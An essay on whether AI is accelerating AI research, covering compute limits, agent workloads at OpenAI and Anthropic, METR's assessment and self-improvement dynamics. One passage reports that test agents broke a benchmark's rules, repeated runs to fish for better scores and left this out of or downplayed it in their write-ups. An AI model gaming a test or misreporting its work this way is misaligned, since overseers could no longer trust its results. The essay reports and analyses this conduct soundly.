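More efficient software doesn't let a laboratory run more experiments if they need to be close to frontier scale. If the laboratory uses that software to train a more capable model on the same chips, an experiment at 1% of the new model's scale still takes 1% as much compute as training the model, so it can't run any more of them than before. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about $4.5 billion of compute in 2024 beyond its final training runs. If each experiment used 1% as much compute as all the final runs combined, OpenAI could have run at most 900, however many researchers it had.

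Davidson has two answers. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were the main limit, software progress should have slowed.

The second answer is weaker than it looks. The leading laboratories have acquired a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of large experiments they can run may not have fallen. Software progress could also have slowed without anyone noticing, because estimates of its speed are so imprecise.

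The first answer depends on whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. Henry Josephson calls this a crux of the debate in a guest essay for Epoch AI. Barnett's catalogue offers some evidence that small-model improvements carry over, since about half of its innovations needed little compute to develop. But one of the researchers Forethought interviewed pointed out that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2, even though it works well on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models could have wrongly abandoned it.

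### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is probably the best-known case of skilled researchers working with restricted access to chips. US export controls prevent it from freely buying the most advanced ones. In January 2025, according to *A year after the DeepSeek crash* (Barron's, 2026), investors took its reported training cost of $5.6 million as evidence that expensive Nvidia chips were becoming obsolete. Demand for chips kept growing, however.

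DeepSeek shows that good engineers can achieve a lot with limited hardware. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Touts New Training Method as China Pushes AI Efficiency* (2026) describes one of the company's methods for training models with less computing power and energy, which DeepSeek tested on models with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. Chinese developers in general have also stayed fairly close to the frontier, taking about seven months on average to match a new American model, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Barron's. China's internet leaders made about $57 billion of capital investments in 2025, compared with around $400 billion for the largest, mostly American, cloud companies.

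But matching an existing model takes much less research than building the first one. As Epoch AI notes, if most of the cost of a frontier model is exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce the result for much less. DeepSeek could draw on years of published research. Its new training method, for example, builds on 2024 work by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Distillation (training on another model's outputs) may also have helped DeepSeek by letting it benefit from American developers' compute. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation as threats to Chinese laboratories, whose models may fall up to nine months behind.

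DeepSeek's skilled staff also couldn't fully make up for poor chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, the company tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers while developing a new flagship model, but the results weren't good enough. It reportedly made progress only after moving some of the training to Nvidia chips, which were allegedly smuggled. This suggests that compute was a constraint, but also that DeepSeek had more advanced hardware than the export rules were supposed to allow. Without knowing how much of that hardware it had, we can't tell how far its researchers' skill replaced computing power.

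## How much AI research work do AI systems now do?

AI agents now do part of the research work at leading laboratories. They write code, launch and monitor training runs, and analyse the results. To count these agents as part of research effort, a forecaster needs to know how much work they do and how good it is. The laboratories publish much better figures on the quantity of this work than on its quality.

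### How many hours agents work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the hours agents ran in the company's research organisation with the hours its people worked. Until June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday.

OpenAI updated these figures in November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that agents had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Agents also run at weekends, so this figure isn't directly comparable with human workdays. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday.

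If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's day, the August figure would mean that OpenAI's research workforce was 4.1 times as large as its human staff. With λ at 0.4, research would then be about 1.8 times as fast. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are only 24.8 hours of running time, and that OpenAI hasn't shown that scientific output rose to match. An agent can write in minutes a program that would take a person all day, or spend all night on an approach that doesn't work.

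Spending on agents has also risen quickly. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The November report, also titled OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day in October, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Use is very uneven, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day.

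In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If they ran around the clock, they worked 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 17 for every Anthropic employee, including sales staff.

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with people, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI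 R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI estimated in a November report how often agents complete research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

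According to the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task in an earlier set of results had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can distort the success rate. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

Those earlier results also counted tasks as successful when a person had helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count only tasks completed without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, though it adds that apparently finished work can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to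 fix.

Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report with two more from a Russian news story about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
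| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If researchers first give them only coding tasks and later switch to 39% monitoring and 61% coding, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% even though the agents are no better at either. OpenAI warns that a changing mix of tasks may explain part of its trend.

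The changing mix of tasks could also hide improvement. Researchers gave agents longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, and if the tasks within each time range got harder too, agents improved more than the figures show. Publishing success rates for each type of task in March and October would help settle this.

Other signs suggest that agents do work that people used to do. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may not be the main cause.

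### Who comes up with the ideas

High-level planning is still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents do. Infobae reports that, according to pre-training researchers, people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and AI helped to implement them.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

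These recollections from a few people suggest that agents' contribution to pre-training ideas grew within a few months, although it can be hard to say who had an idea first in a long conversation. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

Outside researchers have directly tested whether agents can devise and carry out new research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a new method for post-training a model. The benchmark for success was SDPO, a recent method devised by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

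Sol's method initially seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains that came from breaking the test's rules, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could score well by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5's notes describe its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns entirely. People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the labour that agents save.

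Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method's score. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly recreating SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Agents therefore seem to have trouble carrying out this kind of research, not just thinking of it.

However, the test sets a high bar, because SDPO is a published success and most human attempts to invent a better training method probably fail too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same 3,000 hours.

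### What happened when agents had a week to write a paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives differ from the data it was built for. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's question, six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional money for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

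They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing GPU machines and wrote code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline, ask for clearer writing and handle practical matters such as passwords. This was better than expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

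The agents started with hypotheses similar to the original researchers', but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their AI budget. Their AI reviewers found many of the problems the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

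These results call for caution, partly because the human reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also studied only two papers, but when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems. Unlike Owen and Bye, they found no significant attempt to misrepresent results.

Agents do much better when they have a clear number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several such cases, including one in which agents beat a human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small model as fast as possible. They note that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of frontier AI development is this kind of optimisation and how much requires open-ended research. If most of it is optimisation, agents could do a large share of the work even if they can't write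 a good paper.

Both tests used models that are no longer the best available, but newer ones still fall short on some ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Why a tenfold speedup of part of a job isn't a tenfold speedup

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, five of them spent coding and five spent choosing the question, planning experiments and interpreting results. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, it takes half a day. The other work still takes five days, so the project takes 5.5 days, only 1.8 times as fast as before. If the researcher also needs a day to check the agents' code, the project takes 6.5 days and the speedup falls to 1.5 times.

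Amdahl's law applies here too. In the earlier formula, p is now the share of the work that agents speed up, and s is how much faster they make it.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 75% | 3.1× | 4× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |

The share of research work that AI systems do should be measured by how much working time those tasks took before agents arrived. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a share of code, and the share of engineering work could be much smaller. If coding took up 40% of Anthropic engineers' time, and Claude writes 80% of the code ten times as fast, only 32% of the work has sped up, and the whole job goes 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic ran into this problem when Claude began producing much more code and the company was held back by how quickly people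 could review it.

The calculation can underestimate the benefit of AI because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same order. When coding takes little time, a researcher may run ten small experiments instead of spending days choosing one. A researcher can also do other work while an agent is running.

### METR's attempts to measure the time saved

The most direct way to measure the effect of AI tools is to compare similar tasks done with and without them. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

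Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that they thought AI had made them faster. The tools have since improved enormously, so the slowdown no longer applies. But the developers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, including the 50% gain that Anthropic staff reported in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

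METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The 10 developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

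METR had trouble finding people willing to work without AI for its trial. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

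Other problems made the data worse. METR cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some off taking part. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it estimated a speedup of only about 20%. That estimate applies to open-source developers using tools from late 2025. No comparable trial covers researchers at a leading laboratory using the agents of late 2026.

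METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. In July, METR (2026) also described testing agents on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise. Further improvement on these problems is more likely to be useful in practice than a good score on an ordinary benchmark.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

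The headcount answer implies that 60% of the team with agents would achieve as much as the whole team without them. If λ is 1, this means agents make the team about 1.7 times as fast. If λ is 0.4, losing 40% of the staff would slow research by about 18%, so agents make the team only about 1.2 times as fast.

The answers also give some evidence on whether compute or labour is the tighter limit. If losing 30% of compute is as bad as losing 40% of staff, a given percentage of compute matters more than the same percentage of staff. In the constant-elasticity formula with ρ at 0, this gives compute a weight of about 59%, not far from its two-thirds share of the cost of training models.

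Still, these answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and the people giving them may misjudge how much AI helps them. A team that has organised its work around agents would also need time to readjust if it suddenly lost them, so its answers may exaggerate how much agents have added compared with never having had them.

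## Has AI progress sped up, and what caused it?

AI agents could do a large share of a laboratory's research work without its models improving any faster. To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers score successive models on a common scale and check whether the scores have started rising faster over time. Progress at Anthropic probably has sped up. METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The evidence of a speedup at other developers is weaker. The cause of the change at Anthropic is hard to establish because the company has kept most of the relevant data secret.

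### How the ECI is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It used 37 of them in early 2026, as Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

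When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. If a is 1, raising C by one unit takes the score to 73%, a second unit to 88% and a third to 95%. The score rises by less each time, but each step is the same size on the index.

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the gap between them. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But if capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed, each point requires about the same percentage increase in effective compute. More points per year would then mean that effective compute is doubling faster.

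The S-shaped curve is still an assumption. A different curve could rank the models in the same order but put more distance between the best ones, which would make recent progress look faster.

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI describes the rise since then as linear. Progress at the public frontier therefore seems to have sped up around 2024, but this trend shows no further acceleration in late 2025.

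### Choices that change the answer

Researchers usually test for acceleration by fitting one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The result depends a lot on the baseline. If a laboratory's index rises 8 points in one year and 16 in the next, its yearly gain has doubled. But if the index rose by an average of 12 points a year before those two years, the latest gain is only a third larger than that average.

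Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which companies' models are plotted. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, probably with more internal benchmarks. On that version, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two, according to Todd. But when the technology writer Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale and plotted them with models from OpenAI and Google, Mythos was roughly on trend. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data. Mythos was a big jump for Anthropic, which had been behind on the index, but not for the industry.

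Including the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7×, the figure Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9×. Those scores also make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone could argue this from public models alone.

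Measuring the pace of progress with internal models requires comparable dates. Suppose a laboratory always releases its models three months after finishing them. If researchers use release dates for old models and completion dates for new ones, a year of progress will appear to take nine months, making the pace look a third faster than it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dealt with this by using the day when most Anthropic employees got access to a model.

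### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

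They also had access to data that outsiders almost never see. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, trends in the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning, compute for different kinds of training, headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

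In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the difficulty scale. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

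Including models from every developer reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They relied partly on evidence that isn't public. Some of them had changed their minds, as Mowshowitz writes that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

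### What Anthropic redacted

The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

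Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to keep research methods secret, but it means outsiders can see only one published trend and have to rely on METR's word for the rest.

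METR seems to have been fairly open about its possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The published version of such evidence can differ considerably from the private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

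METR discusses that August report in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra believes Anthropic's progress has already "dramatically accelerated". Under the company's policy, that means progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

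The public numbers don't quite establish this. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, its recent rate could be double that average without meeting the company's definition.

### Why METR gave little weight to the staff polls

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the index suggests. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In February, the median answer for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2 times.

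METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions and probably didn't think for long. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. In the February report, Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

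The question of how much AI raises productivity is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one clear interpretation of an earlier 4× figure, under which losing AI would be as bad as having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, at a quarter of the speed. It considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee could truthfully report a 4× gain on the tasks they give to AI but have a much smaller gain overall.

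### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own research. It draws on a survey of senior staff, the share of code that AI writes and an internal capability index. The index rose by 0.118 a month, compared with 0.091 on the earlier trend, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

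That difference is about 30%, so Google's best estimate is an acceleration of 1.3×, the bottom of the range that wouldn't surprise METR. The result isn't significant, but that doesn't rule out a change, because an acceleration of this size would be hard to tell apart from chance with only a few models on each side of the comparison.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

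A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He made the remark in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts could both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if AI helped produce gains that would otherwise have come from elsewhere. But a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than even an imprecisely measured trend.

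| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis of the AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4× |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2× (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic, published with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| Google DeepMind, internal index | 1.3× (not significant) |

All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. But four of the six rows come from the same company's index, so those four are not independent evidence.

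### Which causes fit the evidence?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and improving models, but it would have done so at the old pace too. Before the assessment, many people thought compute was the most likely cause. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested that above-trend compute had produced a temporary jump.

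Anthropic's headcounts weaken the case that hiring caused the acceleration, though one of the company's researchers told METR it was probably the biggest factor. The headcounts imply that staff grew about 2.7× a year both in the first nine months of 2025 and in the year after that. In the Jones equation, steady growth in staff produces steady progress, so hiring would have had to speed up to cause a lasting acceleration. Hiring could still be the explanation if software progress was catching up with the hiring of earlier years, or if Anthropic recruited a few exceptionally good researchers.

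Experiment compute is harder to rule out as a cause. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen enormously, and we can't tell from METR's finding about training compute whether researchers got more chips for their experiments. If they did, each researcher could have tested more ideas, whether or not they used AI. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would stop progress in the next year, but no public figures show how the amount of experiment compute changed around October 2025.

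Reasoning training could have caused a temporary acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, reports that time horizons have been growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. The post expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 50%, compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold even if the total budget stays fixed, but raising the share further can at most double it again.

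Reasoning models explain the speed-up of 2024 better than they explain a change in October 2025, when they were already a year old. They may still have affected METR's comparison, because its baseline starts six months before they existed and may therefore be too slow. As a rough illustration, suppose progress ran at Epoch AI's 6 points a year for half of the baseline period and 14 for the other half, for an average of 10. If progress then rose to 19 points a year, it would be 1.9 times the baseline but only 1.4 times the pace the company had already reached.

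METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The lower figure for all developers fits this explanation, since Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have been catching up. If so, part of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic and should fade.

Benchmark tuning could also exaggerate the change. The AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves performance on these tasks most directly. Anthropic could have optimised more for its internal benchmarks over time. A constant amount of tuning raises every score without changing the slope much, so tuning would have had to increase after October 2025 to explain the acceleration. Saturation is a separate problem because when the best models get nearly every question right, small differences in their scores lead to large differences in estimated capability.

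Revenue is harder to inflate by tuning, so Todd uses it as a check on the benchmarks. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8× in early 2026. But growth in the total would have sped up even if OpenAI and Anthropic had kept to their earlier rates, because Anthropic had been growing about 10× a year, compared with 3× to 4× for OpenAI, and became a larger share of the total.

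### Can AI assistance account for it?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

AI could plausibly speed up research by making it faster to test ideas. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Most of the benefit still comes from AI helping people rather than from agents working alone.

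Cotra works out how large the benefit would have to be. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the acceleration:

software speedup = 1 + (A − 1) · (1 + g_C/g_S)

Here A is the overall acceleration, and g_C and g_S are the old growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Cotra gets a software speedup of about 2.5 to 3 times when overall progress doubles, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the acceleration is uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and ρ is 0, labour has to grow by the square of the software speedup, or about 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times.

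This is close to the 12× in the staff polls, but the match depends on the table's assumptions that compute had been growing 5× a year and software 10× a year, and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Software speedup needed | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 1.9× | 2.5× | 6.4× |
| 3× | 4.4× | 19× |

Given METR's range, AI could be multiplying researchers' labour by anywhere from about 2 to about 19, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If software had been improving only 3× a year, accelerating by 1.9× would take about 10 times the labour instead of 6.4. With this much uncertainty, almost any poll result would match some version of the calculation.

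A more serious difficulty is that the index started rising faster in October 2025, when AI was much less useful to researchers. Even for Mythos Preview, which came about six months later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI increased labour productivity only 1.6×. Todd calculates that this would speed up progress by about 1.2×. AI assistance is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the initial acceleration.

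METR agrees that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. But if AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration, either those factors shrank as AI's contribution grew, or progress sped up further during the year and a single line fitted to the scores doesn't show it. METR may have seen evidence for one of these explanations, but the public data don't include enough models to tell.

AI assistance is still probably the best explanation for why progress stayed fast in the second half of 2026. METR ruled out training compute, hiring didn't speed up, and the gain from reasoning training should have been wearing off. But this conclusion comes partly from eliminating other explanations, and experiment compute hasn't been ruled out.

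### What data would separate the causes

Laboratories already have most of the data that could settle this. The most useful data would be monthly figures, starting well before October 2025, on whatever might have changed.

| Possible cause | What would test it |
|---|---|
| AI assistance | Progress by teams that get a new internal model early, compared with teams that get it later |
| More or better staff | Research headcount by team, and when key people joined |
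| Experiment compute | Chip-hours per researcher, excluding training runs for released models |
| Reasoning training | Separate efficiency trends for pre-training and reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark tuning | Scores on new tasks written after the models finished training |
| Slow baseline | The same analysis for each developer, starting from several different dates |

The test of AI assistance would be the most informative because it is the only experiment in the table. A laboratory could choose at random which teams get a new model a few weeks early, then compare how much each team improves the efficiency of training. This would avoid the guesswork of polls and the problem of several inputs growing at once. The teams would have to limit the results they share during the test, or the slower group would benefit from the faster group's discoveries.

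Data on pre-training efficiency would also help, because reasoning training can't explain faster gains there. METR saw separate efficiency trends for pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it may already know whether both sped up. Publishing only the ratio of each trend's new rate to its old one would reveal little about Anthropic's methods.

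## Could the drivers reinforce one another until progress runs away?

If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they improve the software further. Solomonoff's 1985 equations contained a similar loop, in which money bought machine researchers that improved the hardware. The modern version can run without any new hardware. Forethought calls this loop a software intelligence explosion when it keeps getting faster.

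### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time software efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. But the next doubling is harder to achieve. With no parallelisation penalty, it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, where r is the returns to research effort from the Jones equation. The time it takes is therefore:

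next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1, the work doubles along with the workforce, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each one is slower. Forethought gives these examples, starting from a doubling time of one month:

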